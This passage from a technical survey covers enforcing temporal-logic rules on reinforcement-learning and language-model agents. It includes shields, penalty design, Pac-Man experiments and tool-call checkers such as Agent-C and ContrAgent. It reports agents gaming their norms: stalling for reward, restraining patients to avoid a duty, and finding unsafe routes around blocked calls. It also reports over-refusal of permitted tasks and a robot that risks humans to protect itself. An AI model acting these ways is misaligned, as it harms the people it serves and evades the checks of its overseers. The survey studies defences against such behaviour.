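All this depends on the model. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes the robot can disconnect the pump before it starts, and adds a move from s2 back to s0. The method then no longer marks s2 as lost, and the shield lets the robot connect the pump. On the real ward the pump starts by itself, and the robot can no longer guarantee G ¬e. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that a shield needs at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe, and argue that every method needs one.

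A shield of this kind can't enforce a duty that has no deadline, such as G(a → F b), because no finite delay violates it. If the hospital requires the robot to call by the next step, G(a → (b ∨ X b)), the shield can enforce the duty. If a patient falls and the robot doesn't call immediately, the shield blocks every action except the call at the next step.

A shield without probabilities forbids infusions however small the risk. Goodall and Belardinelli's RECREG allows a small total risk and divides it between steps. If the hospital allows a 5% chance of a breach over a shift of 100 steps, each step gets a limit of 0.05%. The agent may take an action if taking it and then following the safest known policy carries a risk below that limit. It still couldn't connect a pump with a 1% risk of a breach, but it could connect one with a one-in-a-million risk. RECREG's guarantee holds from the start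 of training if it is given the true probabilities, but is only statistical if it estimates them from experience.

### Training with rewards and penalties

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trying actions and observing the rewards, without knowing the probabilities in advance. De Giacomo and colleagues use this to impose rules on an agent that has its own task, in a method they named the restraining bolt after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The bolt consists of LTLf formulas, each with a reward that the agent receives whenever the trace so far satisfies the formula. The agent also receives the current state of each formula's automaton, so it can take the past into account. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that learning in this extended setting is equivalent to learning from the original rewards for whole traces.

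Neufeld and colleagues found that this method fails for conditional norms. As long as nobody falls, a formula such as G(a → b) is true, so the robot would earn the reward at every step. In their experiments, agents prolonged their work to collect more of these rewards and got stuck in cycles.

A small version of the merchant game illustrates the problem. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, and the route to the market passes a rock and a tree. The merchant gets 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each resource it delivers. The norm G(at_tree → ¬extract) forbids extracting wood, and the merchant earns a reward of r for each step without a breach. The table compares three policies.

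| Policy | Points from the task | Steps at which the merchant earns r |
|---|---|---|
| Obey: take only ore to the market | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ | 0 to 9 |
| Disobey: take ore and wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ | 0 to 9, except 4 |
| Stall: keep failing to escape from the bandits | −50γ¹⁵ | 0 to 14 |

Obeying is better than disobeying if the reward lost at step 4 is worth more than the wood:

rγ⁴ > 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰, so r > 50 + 100γ⁶

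With γ = 0.9, r must exceed 103.14. Obeying is better than stalling if the points from the task are worth more than the extra rewards at steps 10 to 14:

r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴) < 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵

This requires r to be below 59.99. The merchant does best by taking the wood if r is below about 73.58 and by stalling if r is larger, so no reward makes obeying the best policy. A different γ might help, but the engineer may already have tuned γ for the task.

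The lower limit of 103.14 assumes that the merchant loses r only at the step when it takes the wood. An ordinary automaton for this formula would stay in its breached state, so the merchant would lose every later reward too. The lower limit would then fall to 22.01, and any reward between that and the upper limit of 59.99 would work. But the merchant would still have a reason to stall. If it could keep failing to escape forever, instead of for 15 attempts, the upper limit would fall to 21.62 and again no reward would work.

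Neufeld and colleagues solve this by penalising violations. They replace the compliance specification with the violation specification F(at_tree ∧ extract) and give it a negative reward, so the merchant earns nothing extra by waiting. Obeying is worth about 75.4 points and stalling about −10.3, so obeying is the best of the three policies for any penalty above 103.14.

They also return the automaton to its starting state after each breach of an ordinary conditional norm. Without this reset, a formula that begins with F stays true after the first breach, so the agent receives the penalty at every later step whatever it does. With the reset, each breach brings a new penalty, so the agent still has a reason to avoid the next one.

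The reset matters for the pacifist merchant described earlier, which should avoid dangerous areas but negotiate if it enters one. Neufeld and colleagues used two penalties:

- 5 for F at_danger
- 120 for F(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload), where "unload" means giving up the goods

The merchant had to keep moving towards the market, so it could not avoid the first dangerous area. After 5,000 rounds of training, it gave up its goods there and later took the safe route around the second dangerous area, although the other route had more resources. Without the reset, it would have received the penalty on either route, so it would have gone through the second area too.

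The secondary duty, to negotiate, carries the larger penalty, so the size of a penalty doesn't show how much a norm matters relative to the other. The penalty for failing to negotiate has to outweigh the goods that the merchant gives up by negotiating. A penalty of 5 is enough for entering a dangerous area, probably because a merchant that negotiates there loses its goods again.

Neufeld and colleagues handle exceptions with a reward that cancels the penalty. Their merchant receives a penalty of 100 for extracting wood and a reward of 100 for extracting it while carrying none. After training, it extracted wood exactly once. On the ward, the penalty would apply to F e and the cancelling reward to F(e ∧ c), where c means that an emergency authorisation is in force. If the engineer added a second cancelling reward for patients in a drug trial, F(e ∧ t), and both exceptions applied to the same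 dose, the robot would receive two rewards and one penalty, leaving a net reward for giving an unprescribed drug. A single reward for F(e ∧ (c ∨ t)) avoids this.

The method has weaker guarantees than a shield. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the best policy in the extended MDP is also best for the original combination of rewards and penalties, but that policy may still break a rule if the task reward is large enough. They found their penalties by trial and error and tested the method only in the merchant game. In their later Pac-Man experiments, even the best trained agents sometimes missed their deadline. The agent also learns about a penalty by incurring it, so a hospital should train the robot in a simulator rather than on the ward.

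Penalties do not stop an agent from interfering with the condition that triggers a norm, as the robot that ties patients to their beds does. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls this kind of problem norm avoidance, in which agents game their norms much as other agents exploit loopholes in their rewards.

### What an agent can learn from experience

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that for most LTL formulas, no algorithm can guarantee that a fixed amount of practice is enough for an agent to learn the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. Their standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which requires the algorithm to find, with a chosen level of confidence, a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within a chosen margin of the best. The number of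 practice steps may depend on the size of the environment, the margin and the confidence level, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

They proved that this is possible only for formulas whose truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps. "No unprescribed drug in the first 100 steps" qualifies, but G ¬e and F b do not, because the first e or the first b can come arbitrarily late.

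For example, suppose the robot can take drugs from two cabinets. One contains only the right vials. In the other, one vial in a million is wrong, and the robot doesn't know which cabinet is which. If the robot works forever, using the good cabinet satisfies G ¬e with probability 1, and using the bad one satisfies it with probability 0. But after 10,000 vials from each cabinet, there is a 99% chance that the robot has seen no wrong vial and so has no basis for choosing. More practice would help in this case, but any fixed amount of practice could miss a rarer fault. If the robot takes only 100 steps, the difficulty disappears, because choosing the bad cabinet adds at most a 0.01% risk of a breach.

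This result matters less for a robot that works in shifts of limited length, because every LTLf formula is either true or false by the end of the shift. The engineer can also get around it by using outside knowledge, such as a minimum rate for any fault that can occur.

The theorem doesn't apply to training with discounted penalties, because that training has a different goal. With γ = 0.9, a breach 50 steps away counts about 0.5% as much as an immediate one, so the robot has little reason to prevent it. The policy that minimizes the discounted penalties may therefore not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

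### Temporal rules for language models

Language-model agents act through tool calls, which are requests to other software to do things like look up an order or issue a refund. A sequence of tool calls is a kind of trace. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 check each call against temporal rules before it takes effect, as a shield does, without retraining the model.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Agent-C. A typical rule is that the agent may not look up an order until it has authenticated the customer who placed it. This rule has the same form as the consent rule but needs variables for customers and orders, which LTL lacks. Agent-C therefore uses its own rule language, similar to LTL with variables but without X, and translates the rules into first-order logic. Before each call, a solver checks whether the trace, with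 that call added, can still continue in a way that satisfies the rules. If it can't, the software discards the call and has the model generate another.

Agent-C tests for satisfiability, which is a weaker condition than the realizability that a shield tests for. The difference is small if every rule only bans calls by the agent, because the agent can always refrain from calling. But Agent-C's test would let the care robot connect the infusion pump, since the infusion might finish before the prescription expires.

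Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the rules and the percentage in which it also completed the task.

| Model and setting | Kept the rules: without → with Agent-C | Kept the rules and completed the task: without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
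| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 |

The perfect scores for keeping the rules follow from the design, provided that the formal rules match the company's policy. The last column is more informative because it shows that blocking calls did not stop the agents from finishing their work. The team also wrote 17 requests for the shop in which a customer tries to get something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 29% of these without Agent-C and in none with it. The checks slow the agents down. Ordinary tasks took Qwen3-32B an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without.

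*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which uses LTLf itself. Each rule pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee that the agent must meet. ContrAgent tracks the two formulas separately, so it can report whether the assumption failed or the agent broke the rule. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

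They tested it on SOPBench, a benchmark of operating procedures for banks, hotels, healthcare and four other services. Some tasks are permitted and the agent should complete them. Others are forbidden and it should not. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
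| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the rules in the prompt or using a second model made the agent refuse many permitted tasks. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

Like shields, these systems have trouble enforcing duties that have no deadline. At the end of a session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any outstanding duty and records a failure if the agent does nothing. Agent-C can end a session with an error when required calls may be missing, so its guarantee for completed sessions covers only those that end normally. MENTOR, a system by Anand and colleagues, stops an agent from finishing early, but only until the agent reaches a limit on the number of calls.

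MENTOR also suggests a permitted next step. Anand and colleagues found that agents whose calls were merely blocked often repeated them and never finished. They measured how often an agent complied in all five attempts at a task, using four sets of tasks from their own benchmark. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 34% to 61% on the airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on the shop tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved less on the shop tasks, from 23% to 26%.

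*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a τ-bench study with less encouraging results. Software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this is a single study. Its results are compatible with Agent-C's, since the effect of blocking depends on which actions the software misses and whether the agent can find a permitted alternative.

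The rules in the Agent-C, ContrAgent and MENTOR tests were business procedures, such as authenticating customers, obtaining approval for refunds and checking distances before booking travel. Nobody tested ethical norms as such, although "check the prescription before giving a drug" has the same form as "authenticate the customer before looking up the order". A ban on deceiving patients would be harder to enforce, because deception can occur in the model's text and MENTOR checks only tool calls. ContrAgent can also search the text for fixed patterns, but Xiao and colleagues say that harms in free-form text need a separate check.

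## Hard rules when outcomes are uncertain or rules conflict

A shield can guarantee G ¬e only if the robot can avoid all risk. On a real ward, every dose carries a small chance that the vial contains the wrong drug. A robot may also face two rules and be unable to keep both. In either case, the engineer has to decide what a hard norm still requires.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each step carries an independent 0.001 chance of e. The robot satisfies G ¬e over 1,000 steps only if it avoids e at every step, which has probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the chance per step is 0.002, that probability falls to about 14%.

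Over an infinite trace, both figures fall to zero. If every step carries a breach risk of at least p > 0, the chance of no breach in n steps is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. If this holds for every policy, they all satisfy G ¬e with probability 0, so maximising that probability does not favour a careful policy over a careless one.

The result depends on the risk never fading away. If the robot can permanently seal its drug drawer after 100 steps, it satisfies G ¬e with probability about 90%. If the risk starts at 0.001 and halves at each step, the risks add up to 0.002, so the probability stays above 99.8%.

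One solution is to evaluate each shift separately in LTLf. Another is to compare policies by how often they breach the ban, since one breach per 1,000 steps is better than two. But as Kasenberg and Scheutz point out, temporary breaches don't affect a long-run average. A robot that gave 100 unprescribed drugs in its first week and none afterwards would have an average of zero. Discounting later breaches avoids this, though Kasenberg and Scheutz consider it debatable whether a later wrong should count for less than an earlier one.

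### Accepting no risk

Absolute moral rules raise the same problem when the facts are uncertain. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) describes a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. Nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose, and the only way to save the ten is to shoot him. An absolute ban on intentionally killing the innocent doesn't settle whether to shoot, because it doesn't specify how likely his innocence must be for the ban to apply.

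The strictest view forbids any action that has any chance of breaking a rule. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that almost every action has some chance of breaking almost any rule. Whatever people do, they might be breaking a promise they have forgotten, so on this view an absolute duty to keep promises would make every action wrong.

The hospital's camera passes about 98,600 doses a year, of which 0.8 on average are unprescribed, so each dose it passes has about an 8 in a million chance of being unprescribed. A robot that accepts no risk would have to withhold them all. It could comply with G ¬e by doing nothing. But G ¬h forbids injuries from any cause, and doing nothing also risks injury, so under that rule the robot would have no permissible option.

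At the other extreme, the ban could apply only when a breach is certain. As Huemer notes, almost nothing is certain, so the ban would hardly ever apply. If the expected benefit was large enough, the robot could give a drug that was 99% likely to be unprescribed.

### Setting a limit

Suppose the hospital sets a limit of 5%. The robot may give a drug if the chance that it is unprescribed is below 5% and the patient needs it badly enough. Two patients are in severe pain, and each of their vials has a 4% chance of being wrong. The robot may treat either patient, whether or not it treats the other. But if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one breach from treating both is

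1 − 0.96² = 7.84%

This is over the limit, so the robot may perform either act but not both. That conflicts with a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", under which it is appropriate to do both A and B if it is appropriate to do each whether or not one does the other. Jackson and Smith had already used this kind of case to argue against thresholds.

A defender could apply the limit to the whole series of acts, as RECREG does when it divides a total risk among the steps of a shift. The robot would then treat the first patient and refuse the second, even though the second patient's vial is no riskier. Huemer argues that this fails when there are many acts. If courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was at most a thousandth of the limit (0.005% here), a million convictions at that risk would still include about 50 innocent people. The risk of the whole series would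 be far over the limit, so the rule would forbid almost any system of criminal justice.

If each agent counts only its own acts, the standard of proof depends on who is judging. One jury might need 95% certainty of guilt, while another needs 99% because it has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence. On the ward, the result also depends on the period the hospital chooses. A robot that runs the full 5% risk it is allowed on every shift will more likely than not have breached the ban after 14 shifts.

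Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the threshold for rules that rest on what an individual is entitled to object to. For such rules, the threshold applies to each person's risk separately. Each patient faces a 4% risk, and neither faces the combined risk of 7.84%, so the robot may treat both. To apply this, the engineer needs a separate proposition for each patient, eᵢ = "the robot gives patient i an unprescribed drug", and a limit on the chance of violating each formula G ¬eᵢ.

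Huemer accepts that a view of this kind makes some progress, although two 4% doses for the same patient bring the problem back. His main objection is that an agent can spread the risk by choosing its victims at random. He imagines a limit of 10% and a soldier with three ways to end a just war, each of which would save many times more lives than it cost:

- Shoot one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
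- Bomb a building with 500 people in it, with a 10% chance that they are all innocent.
- Have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

The limit forbids only the shooting, because nobody in the building or the cities faces a risk above 10%. Similarly, a robot that gave an unprescribed drug to one of 100 patients at random would expose each patient to only a 1% risk, but it would be certain to violate G ¬e. The hospital could prevent this by also limiting the risk of violating G ¬e, but then the two 4% doses would together exceed the limit again.

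It is also unclear why the limit should be 5% rather than 4% or 6%. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a limit from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. In his example, someone may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but would rather go to a game. Fulfilling an absolute duty has infinite positive value, and violating one has infinite negative value.

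| | There was a promise | There was no promise |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | +∞ | 5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | 20 |

Painting is worth at least 20 only if there was a promise, and the game only if there wasn't. Painting therefore dominates exactly when the probability of a promise is at least 50%. This threshold isn't arbitrary, but it is much too high for a hospital, because dominance alone wouldn't rule out giving a drug that was 49% likely to be unprescribed.

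### Strict priority and weights

Under strict priority, the robot first minimises the chance of breaking a hard rule, and considers its task only to choose between policies that tie. Unlike a ban on all risk, this still lets the robot choose when every option carries some risk. But if doing nothing is the only option with no risk, the robot does nothing.

A tiny change in probability can then reverse what the robot should do. The robot should treat the patient if a vial is certain to be right, but must not if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it is wrong. Refusing treatment therefore goes from impermissible to required. This violates continuity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists among the axioms behind expected utility theory. Continuity requires that an impermissible option stay impermissible when the probabilities change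 very slightly.

*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) argues that absolutist theories can give enough guidance under risk if agents ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. The robot could then ignore a risk of 8 in a million on each dose. But over a year's doses, those risks add up to the 55% chance of a breach calculated earlier.

Huemer would instead give the ban a finite weight w, so that a chance p of breaching it counts for p × w against an act. The two risky doses count for 0.04w each and 0.08w together, so if each is worth giving, both are. The drawback is that a large enough benefit would justify giving a drug that the robot knows is unprescribed. Huemer accepts this, and adds that rights and justice can still be important enough that only extreme circumstances override them.

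| Rule | One dose with a risk of 8 in a million | Two doses with a risk of 4% each | A drug known to be unprescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | Withhold | Withhold both | Withhold |
| 5% limit per act | May give | May give both | Withhold |
| 5% limit per shift | May give, within the allowance | May give one | Withhold |
| 5% limit per patient | May give | May give both, to different patients | Withhold |
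| Strict priority | Withhold | Withhold both | Withhold |
| Weight w | Give if the benefit exceeds 0.000008w | Give each if its benefit exceeds 0.04w | Give if the benefit exceeds w |

The table assumes that the robot can always withhold a drug without risking a breach.

### Suspending a norm at a cost

Two norms conflict when both are in force and the robot can't keep both. In standard deontic logic, a conflict implies that everything is obligatory, which Kasenberg and Scheutz call normative explosion. A planner that maximises the chance of keeping all the norms can't choose between policies either, as mentioned earlier. Their method of suspending norms avoids both problems:

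1. Each norm has a weight and its own automaton.
2. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it.
3. The automaton of a suspended norm skips that step and stays in its current state, and the agent incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight.
4. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost, discounted with γ = 0.99.

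They tested this on the simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in four scenarios. They used the weights given earlier (1 for cleaning, 200 for damage to the robot and 40,000 for injury to humans) and a weight of 5 for not interrupting a human who is talking.

| Scenario | Norms in force | Costs of the main options | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human keeps making messes and the battery runs down | Cleaning | Recharging suspends the norm briefly; a dead battery suspends it for ever | Cleans, stopping to recharge |
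| A puddle would damage the robot but evaporates in three steps | Cleaning, damage | Wait: 2.97. Vacuum: 200 | Waits, and cleans the other room if necessary |
| Broken glass could injure the human | Cleaning, damage, injury | Leave it for one step: at least 5,001. Vacuum: 200 | Vacuums the glass |
| There is broken glass, and the robot can warn the human, who is on the phone | All four | Warn, then leave the glass for ever: 103.96. Vacuum: 200 | Interrupts the call and leaves the glass |

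In the last scenario, the robot takes one step to reach the human, who is still on the phone with probability 0.8. The cost of warning is therefore

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96

The second term is the penalty for never cleaning the room again, and it depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.995, the total would be 203.98 and the robot would vacuum the glass, even though the norm weights are unchanged.

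Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the weights themselves, so the scenarios show only that the method can produce sensible behaviour. The method also requires the probability of every outcome, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms.

### Ranking values

In Grandi and colleagues' framework, a moral conflict exists when no plan satisfies all the robot's values. They resolve conflicts by sorting the values into ranked levels. If the robot instead simply dropped as few values as possible, and could satisfy only one of "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", dropping either would count as equally good.

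Within a level, the robot can prefer a plan that satisfies every value another plan does and at least one more, or it can compare plans by the number of values each satisfies. The first method leaves some plans incomparable.

In their example, someone is blocking a robot that delivers blood in a hospital. The robot can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its top value is G ¬dangerous and its second is G ¬annoyed. It also has the goals of reaching its destination and doing so without delay. What the robot does depends on where its designer ranks these goals:

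| Rank of the goals | Away from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Below both values | Asks | Asks |
| Between the two values | Sounds the horn | Asks |
| Above both values | Sounds the horn | Sounds the horn |

The middle ranking suits an urgent delivery. The last one is of the kind that Grandi and colleagues advise ruling out.

They prove that comparing two given plans takes only polynomial time. The robot can also explain its choice easily, because one value or set of values always decides between two plans. Finding the best plan is much harder. Deciding whether the values conflict is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether a better plan exists within a given length.

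The framework assumes that every action has a known result, so it doesn't cover risk. It is also less suited to values that a robot can satisfy to varying degrees.

### Penalties that reproduce a ranking

Numerical penalties can reproduce a strict ranking if outcomes are certain. *What to Do When You Can't Do It All* (Rahmani and O'Kane, 2020) describes a robot that entertains the residents of a retirement home. One hard LTL formula requires the robot to keep visiting both common rooms, and the planner rejects any plan that violates it. The other formulas, about juggling and balloon animals, are soft and ranked by importance. Violating the i-th most important of n soft formulas adds a penalty of nⁿ⁻ⁱ. With three soft formulas the penalties are 9, 3 and 1, so violating the most important one adds more than violating the other two together.

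When outcomes are uncertain, these numbers no longer preserve the ranking. A 1% risk of violating the top formula has an expected penalty of 0.09, which is less than the penalty of 1 for certainly violating the lowest. To restore the ranking, a norm's weight has to exceed the largest possible gain from everything ranked below it, divided by the smallest difference in risk between two policies. If the infusion pump carries a 1% risk of a breach, the weight must be more than 100 times the benefit of the infusion, and if the risk is one in a million, more than a million times.

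Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, compute penalties of this kind. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps a separate score for each objective. Their method has four steps:

1. The designer ranks the norms and writes a violation specification for each.
2. A program finds every policy that would be best for some choice of penalties, and calculates its expected discounted number of breaches of each norm.
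3. It selects the policy with the fewest breaches of the top norm, using the lower norms in order to break ties.
4. It calculates the smallest penalties that make this policy the best one for the agent to learn.

They prove that a policy with the required priorities always exists, and that any policy optimal under the computed penalties has those priorities.

In the main test, the merchant's highest-priority norm was to reach the market before sundown, and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. When it had only the second norm, it circled near its home until time ran out. With both, it crossed the one dangerous area it couldn't avoid and stayed out of the other.

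The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing sundown and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The sundown norm ranks higher but has the smaller penalty, probably because a merchant that misses the market also loses its sales. For the pacifist merchant, the program computed that penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 were enough. The team had previously found penalties of 5 and 120 by trial and error.

The ranking applies to discounted breaches rather than strictly to the norms themselves. With γ = 0.9, two breaches ten steps ahead count for about 0.70 of a breach now, so the method would rank them as better than one immediate breach. It also requires a lot of computation. Computing the two penalties in the main test took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, even though the game is small.

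### The Pac-Man study

For their 2026 study of Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues needed a cheaper method. Pac-Man moves through a maze with 55 food pellets, two ghosts that wander at random and two power pellets. It gets 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for eating them all, loses a point at each step and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. After a power pellet, it can briefly eat the ghosts for 200 points each, up to four times in a game. The team trained agents on combinations of these norms:

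- "Vegan": eat no ghosts.
- "Vegetarian": eat no ghosts except blue ones. This is "vegan" with a strong permission.
- "Hungry": eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- "Penalty": after eating a ghost, give up a turn.

They used two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO. For each combination, they tried 100 sets of penalties between 50 and 5,000 and kept the best. They then trained 20 new agents with those penalties and tested each on 10,000 games. These are the averages:

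| Norms in training | Algorithm | Games that broke "hungry" | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 65% | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 73% | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.05 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.02 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry + vegan | DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
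| Hungry + vegan | PPO | 4% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry + vegetarian | DQN | 17% | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry + vegetarian | PPO | 5% | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| Hungry + vegan + penalty | DQN | 12% | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry + vegan + penalty | PPO | 3% | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

For agents trained without norms, the table counts every ghost as forbidden. About half of those they ate were blue.

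"Vegan" alone almost eliminated ghost-eating, and the agents won more games than before. They scored less because they gave up the 200 points for each ghost.

"Hungry" and "vegan" conflict once the score reaches 100, because "hungry" requires Pac-Man to have eaten a ghost by then and "vegan" forbids eating any. "Hungry" had the higher priority, so the ideal agent would eat exactly one ghost, before the deadline. PPO came close, eating more than one ghost in only 5.6% of games and eating a ghost after missing the deadline in another 1.6%.

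DQN failed on this pair. It ate a ghost in fewer than 10% of games and broke "hungry" in 41%, so in about half of its games it ate no ghost and its score never reached the deadline of 100. Agents trained on "hungry" alone didn't avoid the deadline this way. The averages don't show whether DQN avoided scoring or died early, but its score and win rate were low, so it resolved the conflict poorly either way.

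Allowing the agent to eat blue ghosts removes the conflict, since eating one early satisfies both norms. PPO still ate an average of one forbidden ghost every two or three games, probably because it had trouble telling the ghosts apart. With a different set of penalties, DQN broke "hungry" in only 8% of games and ate 0.05 forbidden ghosts per game, so some of the remaining breaches come from the choice of penalties. Agents with the "penalty" norm, a contrary-to-duty obligation, almost always gave up their turn after eating a ghost.

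The team also trained DQN agents on images of the game. The agents learned "vegan", "vegetarian" and "hungry" separately, but training failed when the team combined "hungry" with another norm. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the failure to the delay between passing up a ghost and incurring the penalty at a score of 100.

### The car that stays in the garage

Neufeld and colleagues decided against a strict ranking for the Pac-Man agents. Their example is a self-driving car whose highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Every journey risks a collision and staying in the garage does not, so under a strict ranking the car would stay in the garage whatever its passengers want.

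They therefore scored each trained policy with a weighted sum that includes its game score, as a share of the maximum, and the share of possible breaches it avoided for each norm. They multiplied the share for "vegetarian" by 10 and the share for "hungry" by 10². Avoiding one more percentage point of possible "hungry" breaches then added as much to the sum as avoiding ten more points of "vegetarian" breaches. A base larger than 10 brings the sum closer to a strict ranking.

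The choice of base was tested by recalculating which penalties would win with other bases. In this game, larger bases, which make the ranking of the norms nearly strict, reduced breaches of the higher norm, "hungry", only marginally and led to many more breaches of the lower norm, "vegetarian".

The garage example is a good argument against minimising risk above all else, but not against setting a limit on it. If the law sets a maximum collision risk per kilometre, the car can leave the garage whenever it expects to stay below that maximum, and a passenger's hurry can't justify exceeding it.

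### Whether a weighted norm is still hard

A norm with a finite weight isn't hard in principle, because a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty for breaking it. It can still have the same effect as a hard norm if no available gain is that large.

For the vacuum-cleaning robot, suspending its other three norms at every step forever carries a total penalty of (1 + 5 + 200)/(1 − 0.99) = 20,600. One step of human injury now carries a penalty of 40,000, so the robot would never accept a certain and immediate injury to satisfy its other norms. But a 0.4% risk of an injury carries an expected penalty of only 160, which is less than the 200 for one step of damage to itself, so if those were the only two options, the robot would put a human at risk to protect itself.

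Penalties can reproduce a strict ranking, but only for the model used to compute them. If the merchant's map gained a much richer route through a dangerous area, the old penalty might no longer keep the merchant out, and someone would have to compute a new one.

For the hospital, a limit on risk is probably the best substitute for a hard norm. Above the limit, no benefit can justify giving the drug, and below it the robot can do its work. The paradox of the two 4% doses remains, but it is a less serious problem for a hospital than for a moral theory. A hospital that sets a yearly risk allowance and divides it between shifts has a practical reason to refuse a dose that would exceed the allowance, even if that dose is no riskier than the last one.

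LTL can't express such a limit, because a formula is true or false of a single trace, while a probability depends on all the traces a policy could produce. The hospital has to record the limit separately from G ¬e, along with the period it covers and whether it applies to each patient or the whole ward.

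## Ethical distinctions the formulas cannot draw

LTL also cannot express several moral distinctions. If two cases differ morally but produce the same trace, every formula has the same truth value on both, so no formula can distinguish them. Each such result holds only for a particular set of propositions.

### Intention

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, one doctor injects a large dose of morphine to hasten a terminally ill patient's death. Another gives the same dose to relieve pain, foreseeing that it will hasten death. Under the doctrine, the first doctor acts wrongly and the second may act permissibly. (According to the entry, opioids given for pain do not in fact tend to hasten death.) Both doctors produce the trace {dose}, {relief}, {death}, so no formula over these three propositions forbids one act and allows the other.

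The doctrine also requires that the bad effect not be the means to the good one. This requirement is about causation, but LTL's temporal operators express only the order of events in time. A bomb aimed at a factory may kill civilians a step before the factory collapses, even though their deaths do not cause the collapse.

Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, distinguishes such cases with a STIT logic, short for "sees to it that". STIT logics treat the future as a tree of possible histories, and an agent's action rules some of them out. The formula [α]φ, "α sees to it that φ", is true if φ holds on every history that α's current action leaves open. Ramírez Abarca adds K_α φ for "α knew that φ" and I_α φ for "α intended φ". The second doctor then satisfies

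K_α death ∧ ¬I_α death

The truth condition for I_α counts a side effect as intended when the agent is certain of it. An intention is a set of situations that the agent considers possible before acting, and I_α φ is true if φ holds in every situation in one of the agent's intentions. If a doctor is certain that relief can come only with an earlier death, every situation in which the patient gets relief is also one in which the patient dies earlier, so a doctor who intends relief counts as intending death. But defenders of the doctrine of double effect hold that a bomber can be certain that civilians will die without intending their deaths.

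Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, formalised the doctrine in another logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus. They simulated scenarios that researchers had used to test whether people follow the doctrine. Some critics deny that intentions affect whether an act is permissible. If they are right, a rule that ignores intention can guide action just as well as one that includes it, though a hospital may still consider intention when it assigns blame.

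### Knowledge

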